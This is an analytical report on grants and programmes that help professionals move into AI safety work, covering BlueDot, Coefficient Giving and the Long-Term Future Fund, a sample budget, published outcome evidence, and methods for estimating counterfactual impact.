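Coefficient Giving looks for people who have thought hard about catastrophic risks and have skills that could make a substantial difference. It accepts that a plan may not work, but wants applicants to explain how they would enter a career and how that career would reduce risk. A lawyer who says only that they want to "work in AI policy" would probably fail this test, and would do better to explain which laws they hope to influence and from what kind of job.

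Coefficient Giving may turn down a strong applicant who has equivalent support from another source, but does not say whether the applicant's own savings count as support. This matters more to someone with twenty years of earnings than to a student.

Coefficient Giving is more flexible than BlueDot about work during the grant. It has funded part-time study, and recipients may earn money if they report it, though their grant may then be smaller or shorter. A consultant could therefore keep one client as a fallback, which BlueDot would not allow.

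Most of the programme's grants last less than a year. They are one-off by default, according to Mathieu Putz, who worked on the team that runs it, so recipients should not count on a second. Cecil Abungu, the constitutional lawyer who moved into AI governance, did get a second grant, but it was for a PhD.

In May 2026, Coefficient Giving announced that it would assess applications jointly with BlueDot "for the next several weeks", while still making the final decisions itself. That period has long passed, but Coefficient Giving has not announced an end to the arrangement, and the programme remains open. If someone applies to both funders, BlueDot's staff may read both applications, so the second may not get an independent assessment.

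### Rapid Grants and what replaced the Long-Term Future Fund

BlueDot's *Rapid Grants* offers up to $20,000 for time, living costs, travel, computing and events. The application takes about 15 minutes. BlueDot decides in five days on average and pays the whole sum at once, and recipients send a short report within 60 days of finishing. The same 23 countries are excluded, and people already active in the AI safety or biosecurity community have a better chance.

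BlueDot has expanded its Rapid Grants quickly. *We've given out $50,000 in Rapid Grants* announced a $10,000 limit and a scope well beyond computing costs. The total has since reached $4.3 million, but the average grant is about $3,200, so few recipients can be getting close to $20,000.

A grant of this size won't replace a salary for long, but it could help someone qualify for a larger grant. If Nadia earns $180,000 a year, two weeks of unpaid leave would cost her about $7,000. With a Rapid Grant for that amount, she could write her analysis of model theft and then include it in an application for a Career Transition Grant.

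The Long-Term Future Fund used to be another option. It had made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (Lowe Lundin, 2026). Most of its individual recipients were at about the level of a graduate student, postdoctoral researcher or young professor, though it also welcomed people with ten or more years of experience. Some grants paid for upskilling, including one in 2019 that gave someone $10,000 to study AI before starting a PhD.

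Bergal, Zhang and colleagues reported that the fund paid out $12.16 million in 327 grants between January 2022 and April 2023, an average of about $37,000 per grant. These included grants for research and organisations. The fund accepted 37.4% of applications, and its median response time was 29 days.

Some applicants waited much longer. When its future income looked uncertain in 2023, the Long-Term Future Fund put on hold about 40% of the grants it would otherwise have made. A commenter on *Long Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations* who had applied at the end of April reported emailing twice over four months without a reply. Such delays are especially awkward for senior people with long notice periods, who can't safely resign until the money is certain.

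*Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* explains that the managers wanted to spend their time on other work and that several newer funders now make career transition grants. Grants to individuals had also caused legal difficulties for the charity that housed the fund.

EA Funds, which had run the earlier fund, launched a replacement with a full-time team. According to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*, grants are typically between $10,000 and $150,000, individuals can apply at any time, and training is within its scope. But the new fund is mainly meant to support new projects. Lundin argues that the field has many ways to develop people and far fewer ways to start the organisations that could employ them. An operations manager with an idea for a new organisation would therefore be a better fit than one who wants six months to study. The fund started with only about $1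 million and has not yet promised a response time.

Up to three-quarters of the old fund's remaining money, or about $2.8 million, will go to existing applicants and other projects, mostly through a new platform called Lightcone Commons. Evaluators on the platform rank projects, and each donor chooses which evaluators to follow and how much weight to give them. If several donors choose the same project, they split the cost. The first round was due to distribute $15 million to $25 million, with donors including Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Coefficient Giving. Later rounds should follow about every three months. Individuals can apply, but a plan to retrain would compete with proposals for new organisations and research.

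| Source | Size | Time to a decision | Typical or best-suited recipient | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Impact, Career Transition Grants | $20,000–$200,000 | About 2 weeks | Someone ready to leave a job who has already taken concrete steps | Full-time only, few degrees, 23 countries excluded |
| BlueDot, Rapid Grants | Up to $20,000, average $3,200 | About 5 days | Someone with a small project or a path to explore | Same 23 countries excluded |
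| Coefficient Giving | No stated limit | Aims for 6 weeks | A student or professional with a plan for study or exploration | Must lack equivalent funding, normally one grant |
| EA Funds, Transformative AI Fund | Usually $10,000–$150,000 | No target yet | Someone starting a new project | Mainly AI, with retraining a lower priority |
| Lightcone Commons | No stated limit | Rounds about every 3 months | Someone with an early-stage project | Competes with organisations |

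### A budget for six months without a salary

Suppose Nadia lives in the United States with a partner and two children. The family spends $7,500 a month, or $90,000 a year, on everything except health insurance, income tax and pensions. The average American household spent $78,535 in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, but had only 2.4 people.

The cost of health insurance is easy to underestimate because employers pay most of it. An average family plan through an employer costs $28,303 in 2026, of which the worker pays $7,471, according to KFF's *Private Insurance*. If Nadia resigned and paid full price for a similar plan, six months would cost about $14,150. If the family could join her partner's plan, it would cost about $3,740.

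Tax is harder to predict. BlueDot calls its payment a fellowship grant rather than a salary, and tells recipients to get their own tax advice. Some countries exempt certain study and research grants from income tax, but American recipients should generally expect to pay. The budget assumes 20% of the grant goes to tax.

| Over six months | Only Nadia earns | Partner works and insures the family |
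|---|---|---|
| Living costs | $45,000 | $45,000 |
| Health insurance | $14,150 | $3,740 |
| Travel, conferences and computing | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Partner's pay after tax, at $3,000 a month | – | −$18,000 |
| Needed after tax | $63,150 | $34,740 |
| Tax at 20% of the grant | $15,790 | $8,690 |
| **Grant needed** | **$78,940** | **$43,430** |

Both amounts are well within BlueDot's limit, although the first is above its average grant of about $63,000. An old Long-Term Future Fund rule gives a similar result. The fund often set stipends at about 70% of what the person could earn in industry. Oliver Habryka, one of its managers, also thought self-employed people needed 20 to 40% more to cover insurance, payroll taxes and other costs that employers usually pay. For a salary of $180,000, 70% comes to $63,000 over six months, and adding Habryka's 20 to 40% brings the total to between $75,600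 and $88,200.

The budget leaves out retirement saving. Married couples whose oldest child is 6 to 17 put an average of $17,958 into pensions and Social Security in 2024, according to FRED's *Expenditures*, a data series based on the same household survey. Six months of that is about $9,000. Nadia could ask for more money to cover it, or accept a slightly smaller pension.

A larger risk is that the grant ends before she has a job. Suppose she starts applying in the fourth month and begins a new role in the tenth. If nobody else in the family earns, the three months between the end of the grant and the new job would cost them almost $30,000. She may not qualify for unemployment benefit, since she resigned and a grant is not employment.

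Nadia could reduce this risk by asking for nine months of funding instead of six, or about $116,000 on the same assumptions. BlueDot would get the unspent part back if she found a job sooner, so its expected cost would rise by less than the difference between the two requests. The extra months would also let her turn down a first offer that did not suit her.

She could also ask the bank for unpaid leave before resigning. BlueDot's ban on working alongside the grant would presumably still allow this, and she would have a job to return to if the transition failed. Neither leave nor a longer grant would protect her from earning less in AI safety for years afterwards. Before she applies, the family should work out whether it could live on the salary she is likely to be offered, because if it couldn't, the grant would only delay a shortfall.

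### How Coefficient Giving chose which career programmes to fund

Advising, headhunting and courses are usually free to participants, so the organisations that run them also need donors. Coefficient Giving's first open call for organisations that help people into high-impact careers had a deadline of 20 April 2026. The funder wanted to reach mid-career and senior professionals because much of the existing support was for students. Its *RFP on Effective Careers* listed coaching for experienced professionals and headhunting for hard-to-fill senior roles among the ideas for funding. The funder also wanted more programmes in low- and middle-income countries.

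Coefficient Giving staff assessed applications on expected impact for the money, the strength of the plan, any track record, potential to grow, and fit with what Coefficient Giving already funded. They had estimated a 25% chance of receiving more than 40 applications, and received 474. Of these, 111 reached a second, more detailed review, and 28 organisations won grants from the fund that ran the call, a success rate of about 6%. The grants totalled $13,075,301, compared with an original estimate of $5 million, and averaged about $467,000 each. Other Coefficient Giving funds expected to support up to 16 more applicants.

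The most common type of grant went to career advising and fellowship programmes in countries such as Sweden, France and Poland. Staff estimated how many high-impact career changes each programme would produce for its budget. If one programme expects 40 career changes from $400,000 and another expects 20 from the same amount, the first costs $10,000 per change and the second $20,000. The second is the better choice only if its career changes are worth more than twice as much on average, perhaps because it places senior officials while the first places junior charity staff.

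Coefficient Giving said in March that it was still working out how much to value different kinds of career change. Any ranking of programmes depends heavily on those values, so an organisation that places a few senior people could rank high or low for reasons that have little to do with its quality.

Coefficient Giving also estimates that each dollar will produce about $5,500 of social benefit, based on figures for about 85% of the grants. If this held for all the grants, $13.1 million would produce about $72 billion in benefits. Coefficient Giving calls the estimates early and uncertain, and a number this large is not persuasive by itself. The $5,500 figure is also more than 300 times the multiplier of 16.2 that High Impact Professionals calculated for its own work, which suggests that the two organisations are measuring different things.

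The grants only partly match the aim of helping experienced people. Of the 22 that Coefficient Giving named, at least five are for mid-career or senior people, including one to Escape the City, a British platform for people leaving consulting, finance and technology, and one to Pivot to Good, which directs corporate professionals to established programmes. At least four others are for students. The School for Moral Ambition is known for paying mid-career people to leave their jobs, but its grant is for an undergraduate fellowship.

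Very little of the money was specifically for AI safety. Thirteen of the 28 grants support moves into several causes, and the other 15 focus on one or two, most often global health and development. None of the 22 descriptions mentions AI safety as a programme's main purpose. The $13.1 million is therefore a poor measure of the money available to help professionals enter the field.

Organisations that specialise in AI can apply at any time to a separate Coefficient Giving programme, *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI*, which covers training and mentorship in fields including technical research, policy and information security. In an earlier description of the programme, Open Philanthropy gave BlueDot's courses and career advising like Successif's as examples, and promised to make most decisions within eight weeks. Many AI safety organisations could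 already apply there, which may partly explain why global health was so prominent in the 2026 call.

Coefficient Giving expected most grants from the 2026 call to last one or two years and not to be renewable by default. That is short for programmes that serve experienced people. If a programme spends six months recruiting its first group and participants then take a year to find senior roles, a one-year grant will run out before most of them have found one. The organisation would have to persuade its next funder with attendance figures, participants' plans and a handful of early job changes.

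## What became of the people who received transition grants?

Nobody has published the share of transition-grant recipients who later held AI safety roles. The best evidence comes from a tiny programme that began in 2018, a review of early Long-Term Future Fund grants and a few success stories chosen by a funder. Some recipients do move into the field, but a mid-career applicant can't estimate their own chances from this evidence.

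### The first retraining grants

In 2018, Buck Shlegeris, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), began choosing people for MIRI's $150,000 retraining programme. MIRI took no formal applications but invited interested people to email him (MIRI, 2018). He had met all of the first three recipients while recruiting for MIRI.

MIRI gave two people grants of $27,000 each in 2018, according to its *2018 in review* (2019). One recipient, Carroll Wainwright, became a research scientist at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include technology companies and charities.

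Shlegeris later gave a fuller account, when two people had finished and a third was still studying. The two who had finished had both replicated several papers on deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error. One (presumably Wainwright) then got a job in AI safety. The other took a data science job and hoped to work on AI safety at some point.

If these were the two people funded in 2018, MIRI spent $54,000 for one placement, slightly less than BlueDot Impact's average grant today. Two people are too few to estimate a placement rate, because one success in two is consistent with any true rate from about 1% to 99%. The recipients were also in touch with an AI safety employer before they received any money, so they started unusually close to the field.

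Shlegeris was still running the programme in November 2019. Neither MIRI nor its funder appears to have published a final count of recipients or said what the third person did next.

### Reviews of Long-Term Future Fund grants

The Long-Term Future Fund supported many more individuals. In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Sempere (2021), an outsider to the fund, reviewed some of its early grants, made to people and organisations in November 2018 and April 2019. The grantees had had about two years to produce something. Sempere briefly searched Google and two online forums, with little direct contact, and counted a grant as successful if it achieved its stated purpose, or something similarly valuable after a change of plan.

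| Result | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| **Total** | **23** | **$803,650** |

At least 11 of the 23 grants (48%) did as well as expected or better. If the six grants with little information available also succeeded, the rate would be 74%. The 11 successful grants were smaller than average and accounted for 41% of the money. Sempere put the success rate at 30 to 40% without explaining the estimate, and left out another five grants because of a perceived conflict of interest.

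Most of these grants had little to do with changing careers. Robert Miles received $39,000 to make videos about AI alignment, and their average view count rose from about 20,000 to 107,000. Another grant, of $50,000, helped keep a community centre in Moscow open. Only one grant was for upskilling, and its rating is not public, so the review gives no success rate for individual study.

In the review, people who had already done the kind of work they proposed did significantly better than those who had not, which is a useful hint about whom to fund. Individual researchers also mostly did well, and those who didn't seemed to have vaguer plans. The apparent vagueness may be partly hindsight, because the review relied on the fund's short descriptions and a plan can look vague once it has failed.

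The fund may also have chosen differently in later years. According to the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019), an unexpected donation of about $715,000 led it to reopen applications for two weeks, and it then gave $875,150 to 21 grantees. The extra money may have let it take more risks.

In a more recent check, a forum user spent about 20 minutes looking up roughly 18 people who had received early-career grants from the fund, and found that at least 14 (78%) were doing relevant work. This included work on effective altruism and other catastrophic risks as well as AI safety. It is unclear how the 18 were chosen. Another forum user objected that the fund had picked the most persistent and accomplished applicants, who were the least likely to struggle.

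A reader of the report by Bergal and colleagues asked what had become of people with upskilling grants. A member of the fund replied that it was working on a proper evaluation, mostly with outside groups, and hoped to share figures within months. The fund's informal checks suggested that the grants often helped people into useful work sooner. It later said it had commissioned some evaluation but was "unhappy with the results", which could mean that the work was poor or the findings disappointing. By the time the fund closed, it had apparently published no figures on upskilling grants.

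Outsiders would now find it hard to trace what became of the people who received transition grants. Zhang (2024), in *Long Term Future Fund March 2024 payout recommendations*, reports that 13 grantees, who received $529,819 in total, asked the fund not to publish reports on their grants. Experienced professionals may be especially likely to ask for this, since some will not have told their employers they plan to leave.

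### Coefficient Giving's four success stories

Coefficient Giving describes four past recipients on its website, all of whom went on to relevant work. One of them, Alexandra Souly, was a software engineer at Microsoft when she took a BlueDot course and decided to change careers. Her grant paid for a master's degree in machine learning and a summer of preparation. She then interned at the University of California, Berkeley, where she helped write a widely used test of how easily people can trick AI models into ignoring their safeguards. She has now spent two years at the UK AI Security Institute.

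Robi Rahman, who had trained as a chemical engineer, received a grant for four months of part-time study and internships while finishing a master's degree in data science. Rahman later worked for two years at the research group Epoch AI and is now at MIRI. Bryce Cai, the biology start-up founder, planned to work through introductory projects but dropped the plan when SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, offered him an internship. He built a test of how well AI agents can design proteins, and SecureBio hired him. The fourth is Cecil Abungu, the constitutional lawyer.

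These four cases show that the grants can work, but they are presumably among the programme's best. Open Philanthropy's *Support for career development and transitions* does not report how many people shared the roughly $6.7 million spent from 2022 to 2024. If the average grant was $50,000, the money funded about 135 people. Four good outcomes are possible whether nearly all the recipients succeeded or nearly all failed.

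The stories also show how long results can take. Souly needed a degree and an internship before she joined the institute, so a count taken one year after her grant began would not have included her. It probably takes at least three years to judge a grant for a degree, but Cai's route suggests that a few months of exploration can lead to a job fairly soon.

Coefficient Giving requires recipients to report other income, so it should learn about jobs that start during the grant. Its published terms do not mention following up after the grant ends, when many people would find a role.

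### When BlueDot could publish results

BlueDot Impact collects much more information. Recipients submit weekly updates and a final report, and BlueDot may ask them for a short follow-up after the grant ends. It will also know who returned money after finding a full-time job. It does not appear to have published any outcomes yet.

That is reasonable for a programme that started in spring 2026. Suppose a grant lasts six months and recipients then need up to a year to find a role. The outcome for someone who started in May 2026 could be fairly judged by November 2027, and for the last of the first 84 recipients by about May 2028. BlueDot could publish some useful figures sooner. By summer 2027, it should know how many of the 84 finished their grant, left early for a job or gave up. Using information it already has, it could also report these figures separately for AI safety and biosecurity,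 and for people with ten years of experience and recent graduates.

### Is it a good idea to pay people to retrain?

The main argument for these grants is that they let people retrain full time. Three months at 40 hours a week comes to about 520 hours, which would take two years at five hours a week. Replicating several machine-learning papers, as both of MIRI's first finishers did, is hard to do in the evenings after work. A grant also lets people respond to opportunities, as Cai did when the internship came up.

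Grants can also help people who could not otherwise afford to attempt a transition. Abungu said that without his second grant he would probably have had to do other work to pay for his PhD. Souly's grant let her leave Microsoft without worrying about money. But neither BlueDot nor Coefficient Giving reports how much recipients had in savings, so it is unclear how many could have paid for their own transition.

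Critics worry that recipients study alone with too little supervision. People who finished TARA's Saturday course provide some evidence for this, since on average they doubted they would have completed the material alone. The problem should be smaller at BlueDot, which talks to recipients regularly, than at Coefficient Giving, whose terms mention no regular meetings. MIRI's programme was meant to include guidance as well as money.

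Another worry is that months of study produce nothing. Sempere found very little information about six of the 23 grants, but contacting some grantees revealed work that was unpublished or hard to find. An online search alone would therefore exaggerate the number of failures. But work that employers can't see is still a problem for someone looking for a job. If Nadia, the hypothetical security engineer, spent six months on an analysis of model theft that she could not show anyone, she would have little more to offer an employer than when she left the bank.

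As a donor, I would take most seriously the objection that some of the money goes to people who would have moved into AI safety anyway. No figures are available for how much.

Cai expected that without his grant he would have made the same career change several months later. Rahman was already finishing a data science degree, and MIRI's recipients were already talking to MIRI. As with courses, selection can favour people who would have made the move anyway. BlueDot requires applicants to have already taken concrete steps, which probably both raises its success rate and lowers the share of recipients for whom the money is decisive.

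Grants that are easy to get may also attract people who mainly want the money. One person who had benefited from early-career funding argued that such people had become more common as the grants became better known, but gave no figures. BlueDot's interviews and weekly updates should deter some of these people.

### What each additional person costs

With BlueDot's average grant of about $63,000, the cost of adding one person to the field depends on how many recipients enter it only because of the money:

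cost per additional person = average grant ÷ share who enter only because of the grant

If the share is a fifth, the cost is $63,000 ÷ 0.2 = $315,000. The table also shows the cost per year of work, assuming each additional person stays for five years. The last column adds the benefit of another quarter of recipients moving six months earlier.

| Share who enter only because of the grant | Additional people from 84 grants | Cost per additional person | Cost per additional year of work | Including earlier moves |
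|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 42 | $126,000 | $25,000 | $24,000 |
| A fifth | 17 | $315,000 | $63,000 | $56,000 |
| A tenth | 8 | $631,000 | $126,000 | $101,000 |

Earlier moves barely change the cost per year if half of the recipients enter the field because of the grant, but they reduce it by a fifth if only a tenth do. The figures leave out BlueDot's staff time, which would raise the cost, and any money that recipients return, which would lower it. They also include people who go into biosecurity.

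A fifth seems the most plausible of the three shares. If 70% of recipients enter the field and three-quarters of those would have done so anyway, 17.5% of recipients enter because of the grant. The 70% is loosely based on the check of 18 early-career grantees, and the three-quarters is a guess, so the true share could easily be a tenth or a third.

A research manager who allows a group to take on several more junior researchers could be worth $315,000 to a funder. Another applicant for a junior research post almost certainly would not be, because employers already have dozens of qualified candidates.

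## Would participants have entered the field without the programme?

Many participants would have entered the field anyway, but nobody knows how many. An evaluation specialist audited 17 AI safety talent programmes in 2026 and found that none had published a comparison between its participants and similar people who did not take part. The best outside estimate is for AI Safety Camp, which puts newcomers into small research teams. It suggests that 5 to 10% of participants became AI safety researchers because of the camp.

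### What the 17 programmes have published

The audit covered 17 programmes, including fellowships such as MATS and Horizon, the ARENA engineering course, BlueDot's courses and several student programmes. Most serve people early in their careers. The audit did not cover Successif or High Impact Professionals, but they don't appear to have published a comparison group either. The auditor was new to AI safety and had no stake in any of the programmes. They used AI to collect the figures, then checked each one against the programme's own pages.

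| What the programme published | Programmes out of 17 |
|---|---|
| A comparison group or a follow-up of rejected applicants | 0 |
| Outcome measures chosen before a round began | 0 |
| The full cost of each outcome | 1 |
| The response rate of the survey behind its results | 2 |
| Warnings about method next to its main figure | 2 |

Without a response rate, readers can't tell whether a programme heard from nearly all its alumni or only from a few enthusiasts. Some of the highest figures also appear only in advertising. LASR Labs, a research programme, says in recruitment posts that 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security. Talos, a governance fellowship, reports 70% (58 of 83 alumni) in an appeal for donations. Neither has published a report explaining how it got its figure.

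The audit could only cover public evidence, and some programmes have unpublished evidence. Soon after the audit appeared, ML4Good released an assessment it had used in a funding application. ML4Good says the assessment includes a response rate, an estimate for people who did not reply and a full cost per outcome. It plans to add a comparison group for its next round.

### How a high placement rate can hide little growth

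A programme adds someone to the field only if the participant would not have found an AI safety role without it, and the employer would not otherwise have filled that role with someone equally good. A placement rate does not show whether either condition holds. High Impact Professionals tries to allow for both with the two adjustments in its dollar estimates, and 80,000 Hours has counted headhunting cases in which the employer was not otherwise considering the candidate. Where the 17 audited programmes discuss what would have happened without them, they rely on what participants say.

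Suppose two programmes each take 30 people and spend $600,000. One trains junior researchers and the other helps experienced operations managers:

| | Junior researchers | Operations managers |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 30 | 30 |
| In AI safety roles a year later | 24 (80%) | 12 (40%) |
| Would have found such a role anyway | 18 | 4 |
| Entered because of the programme | 6 | 8 |
| Took a job that an equally good outsider would have filled | 4 | 2 |
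| Net gain to the field | 2 | 6 |
| Cost of each person gained | $300,000 | $100,000 |

In this invented example, the research programme places twice as many people as the non-research programme but adds a third as many to the field. Real programmes could differ in the same way, because employers report far more qualified applicants for research posts than for jobs outside research.

Hiring managers, unlike participants, can say whom they would otherwise have hired. The auditor suggests asking them, at the time of hiring, who else was in the final group and what they would have done if the participant had not applied. A programme could email these questions to the manager for each placement it learns about. Data on how long jobs stay vacant and how often employers readvertise them would also help to show where people are scarce.

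Outside AI safety, Animal Advocacy Careers (2022) tried to account in a single number for what both participants and employers would have done without its online course. Its unit roughly equals the benefit of an extra top candidate appearing out of nowhere and taking an average job at an effective animal charity. It estimated that the course had produced five of these units from the people it knew had found relevant paid jobs. The estimate relies mainly on interviews with those people, so it is weak evidence of what the employers would have done. It is still more informative than a placement count, because someone who was about to get the same job anyway adds almost nothing to it.

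Programmes can also help employers without adding anyone to the field. A small organisation that trusts a fellowship's selection can skip some of its own tests of applicants, which saves senior staff time. A donor could reasonably pay for this, but should value it as a service to employers.

### What MATS alumni reported

In 2024, MATS surveyed participants in its first four programmes, the last of which was in summer 2023. It received 72 replies, a response rate of 46%. Of those who replied, 49% were working or interning on AI alignment or control, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently.

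About 85 people did not reply. The true share would be 36% if none of them had stayed in the field and 90% if all of them had. It is probably towards the upper end, since *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cites a later MATS figure of 80% for everyone who took part before 2025. However, independent research is not always funded, so fewer people may have held funded AI safety positions.

Another figure of 78% in the survey is the share who said that a publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. This does not show that MATS caused people to enter the field. The most common kind of publication was a post on the forum LessWrong, and someone who would not have written a post without MATS might still have worked in AI safety. MATS also combined the two answers, so the 78% could consist mostly of people who chose "possibly".

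Thirty percent of MATS alumni would have taken part without any stipend, which was $4,800 a month in summer 2023. The auditor argues that people this committed are the most likely to have entered the field on their own. That is plausible, but someone might also be willing to work unpaid because they see no other way to get an experienced supervisor, in which case MATS could matter a great deal to them.

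MATS has also asked what people would have done instead. It reported that 50% of its 60 scholars in the summer 2023 round might have done independent research, 46% might have studied alone and 41% might have worked at a technology company. Scholars could choose several answers, so the percentages can't be added up. The question also covered only that summer, and someone who spent it at a technology company could have applied to an AI safety organisation in the autumn.

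One alumnus said they probably would not have gone into technical research without MATS, and was less than 70% sure that the change was for the better. Estimating the programme's counterfactual effect requires evidence like this, but the survey does not show how common such cases are. It also provides little evidence about established professionals, because 40% of respondents had a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification and MATS did not report results by years of work.

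### Clay's 647 fellowship profiles

Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* has the largest collection of alumni records, with 647 LinkedIn profiles from nine fellowships, including 218 from MATS and 118 from the Centre for the Governance of AI. It found that around 80% of alumni were still working in AI safety.

Clay warns that this figure is only a rough guide. He produced it quickly, using AI tools and his own judgement, and told a reader that he had no formal definition of working in AI safety. Some people were still on a fellowship when he collected their profiles. If he counted those fellowships as work in the field, the share is too high.

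A larger problem is that Clay could only find people who mentioned the fellowship on LinkedIn, which he estimates is a third to a half of all alumni. A reader pointed out that MATS alone claims 446 alumni, about twice as many as he found. People who have left AI safety may have less reason to mention a fellowship their new employer doesn't know. If the profiles cover 40% of alumni and only half of the others are in the field, the share of all alumni in the field is 62%.

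The profiles are more reliable for tracing how people move between programmes. Of the 647 people, 139 (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship, and 72 had done one afterwards, which roughly shows how much the fellowships' totals overlap. Clay also estimated that about 30 of the fellows (4.5%) worked at leading AI companies outside the safety teams, which some critics of those companies would count as a loss.

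Clay calls the counterfactual question the "Golden Egg" and has asked for collaborators to work on it. Apparently nobody had published an answer by the time of the audit. An adviser from Successif commented that advisees often ask how well fellowships lead into AI safety careers. Clay's data show that many fellows stay in the field, but not whether they stay because of the fellowship.

### The outside assessment of AI Safety Camp

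AI Safety Camp runs on $60,000 to $300,000 a year. Unlike the better-funded programmes, it has paid for an outside assessment and published it in full. Holton and Yagudin (2024) disclose in *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)* that both directors of their research firm had attended the camp. Holton did the investigation independently, but the directors and the camp's organisers could comment on the report before publication.

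The assessment traced 101 people from three online rounds of the camp. Of these, 21 had published nothing on AI before the camp and at least one thing afterwards, not counting their camp project or work that followed from it. Holton and Yagudin then removed people who already had research experience in AI or a related field, because they were more likely to have entered AI safety anyway. That left eight people (7.9%) whose careers the camp had plausibly changed.

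They also surveyed past participants and received only 24 replies, about a tenth of everyone who had attended. Four people said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment work, and eight said it had nudged them in a direction they were already taking. The possible conversion rates vary widely:

| Method | People counted | Share who became researchers because of the camp |
|---|---|---|
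| Every new author owed their start to the camp | 21 of 101 | 20.8% |
| Survey replies represent everyone | 4 of 24 | 16.7% |
| New authors without earlier research experience | 8 of 101 | 7.9% |
| Nobody who ignored the survey changed career because of the camp | 4 of 249 | 1.6% |

Holton and Yagudin settled on 5 to 10%, with 70% confidence. In the same survey, 17 of the 24 people (71%) were working on AI safety or had a side project in it. Advertising that figure as the camp's success rate would have made the camp look about nine times as effective as the 7.9% figure does. The estimate is close to BlueDot Impact's claim to have redirected 20 of the 342 people offered places on its 2022 course, or 6%.

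At 5 to 10%, the camp spends roughly $12,000 to $30,000 per new researcher, although extreme assumptions widen the range to $6,000 to $60,000. BlueDot's transition grants cost far more, at roughly $315,000 for each person they add to the field. But the camp's participants are at an earlier stage and often need more training afterwards.

This method would be a poor way to judge a programme for experienced professionals. A new head of operations may never publish anything and so would count as a failure. The assessment would also leave out a machine-learning engineer with several papers who moved into safety, because it excluded people with earlier research experience. One participant was a software engineer at Google who later joined OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling highly capable AI. Holton and Yagudin thought the camp had probably played a smaller part in that move.

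The assessment has no comparison group, so even the eight cases are a matter of judgement, and some of these people might have published anyway. Holton had expected almost everyone to be heading into the field before they attended, and was surprised to find that several had clearly changed direction.

### Comparing people just above and below the cutoff

Most of these programmes already have a comparison group they have never used. They score applicants, accept those above a certain score and keep the contact details of the rest. Applicants who narrowly missed a place are usually very similar to those who narrowly got one, so later differences between the two groups come largely from the programme. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity design.

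Suppose a fellowship scores applicants out of 100 and admits everyone with at least 70. It looks up 90 people who scored 70 to 74 and 90 who scored 65 to 69. Eighteen months after the decision, 63 of the admitted group (70%) work full time on AI safety, compared with 45 of the rejected group (50%). The programme would normally report a placement rate of 70%. The comparison suggests that the programme caused 18 of the 63 placements and that the other 45 people would have entered the field without it.

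The full method also fits a line through the results on each side of the cutoff and measures the gap between the two lines at the cutoff. It does this because people with 74 points may do better than people with 65 for reasons unrelated to the programme.

This can work even if scores are informative overall, as long as they distinguish poorly between people who are a few points apart. That seems likely in AI safety. When a senior researcher rated 60 junior researchers a second time, the average score changed by only 0.05 points out of ten, but many individual scores changed by more than a point. The two strongest performers had started out as "somewhat above average" and "below average". *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* describes a researcher whom OpenAI twice rejected for internships without an interview, and who later worked at the AI safety organisation Redwood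 Research.

Staff can usually find people's current jobs on LinkedIn, so they don't need a survey. Programmes would need applicants' consent or another legal basis for using their data. They should also publish their definition of success before they look at the results, and have the jobs classified by someone who doesn't know which applicants got in. Otherwise staff could be more generous to their own alumni when deciding what counts as AI safety.

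The biggest difficulty is the number of people required. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 70% and 50%, at the usual 5% significance level, a simple comparison needs about 90 people in each group:

7.85 × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.5) ÷ (0.7 − 0.5)² ≈ 90

(The 7.85 comes from the chosen significance level and chance of detection.) If the real rates are 60% and 50%, each group needs about 385 people. The full method needs more because admission and score are so closely related that their effects are hard to separate. If scores are spread evenly on both sides of the cutoff, it needs about four times as many people as the simple comparison.

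Most programmes are far too small to measure their effect by comparing applicants just above the admission cutoff with those just below it. ARENA takes about 30 people at a time and LASR Labs 12 to 16, and only some of them will have scored near the cutoff. A study with 15 people on each side would miss a true difference of 20 percentage points about four times in five. Programmes would have to combine several rounds or pool their data with each other. Pooling data across programmes would show whether fellowships work on average, but not which ones work best.

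Answering this question for mid-career people would take even more data. If they make up a fifth of the applicants near the cutoff, a study would need 450 people in each group for each to include 90 of them.

Many rejected applicants will join a similar programme, as the overlap in Clay's profiles suggests. If someone rejected by MATS does another research fellowship and finds a job, comparing them with a MATS participant would show little benefit from MATS, even if both fellowships helped a lot. The comparison measures how much MATS adds to the other options available. That figure is what a programme needs when deciding whether to expand, but a donor deciding whether fellowships should exist at all needs to know how participants would have fared without any fellowship.

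The result also applies only to applicants near the cutoff. According to someone who works with ML4Good, its courses of about 15 people run mostly for the best three participants, who often have more impact than the other twelve combined. A comparison at the cutoff would miss any benefit to those three. The auditor replied that outstanding applicants are the most likely to enter the field without help. Neither had data on this, but a cutoff study would at least show whether a programme should offer more places.

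### What cutoff studies of research grants found

Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018) studied early-career research grants by comparing applicants just above the funding threshold with those just below it. According to *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*, those just above it went on to collect more than twice as much money, partly because the unsuccessful applicants stopped competing.

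More funding does not necessarily mean better work. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* found that winners in the UK also attracted more research income, but their academic output was otherwise no different overall, although women who won did improve their citations and influence compared with women who did not. A fellowship could similarly raise the placement rate without making participants any better at the job, because a well-known name on a CV may help them get their next post.

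Without a comparison group, normal progress can look like the effect of a programme. *The Impact of Funding through the RF President's Grants for Young Scientists* found that Russian grant winners increased their article output no more than rejected applicants did. Pooling this result with studies from four other countries gave a small positive effect, which the paper attributed to the winners being productive young scientists who were still improving.

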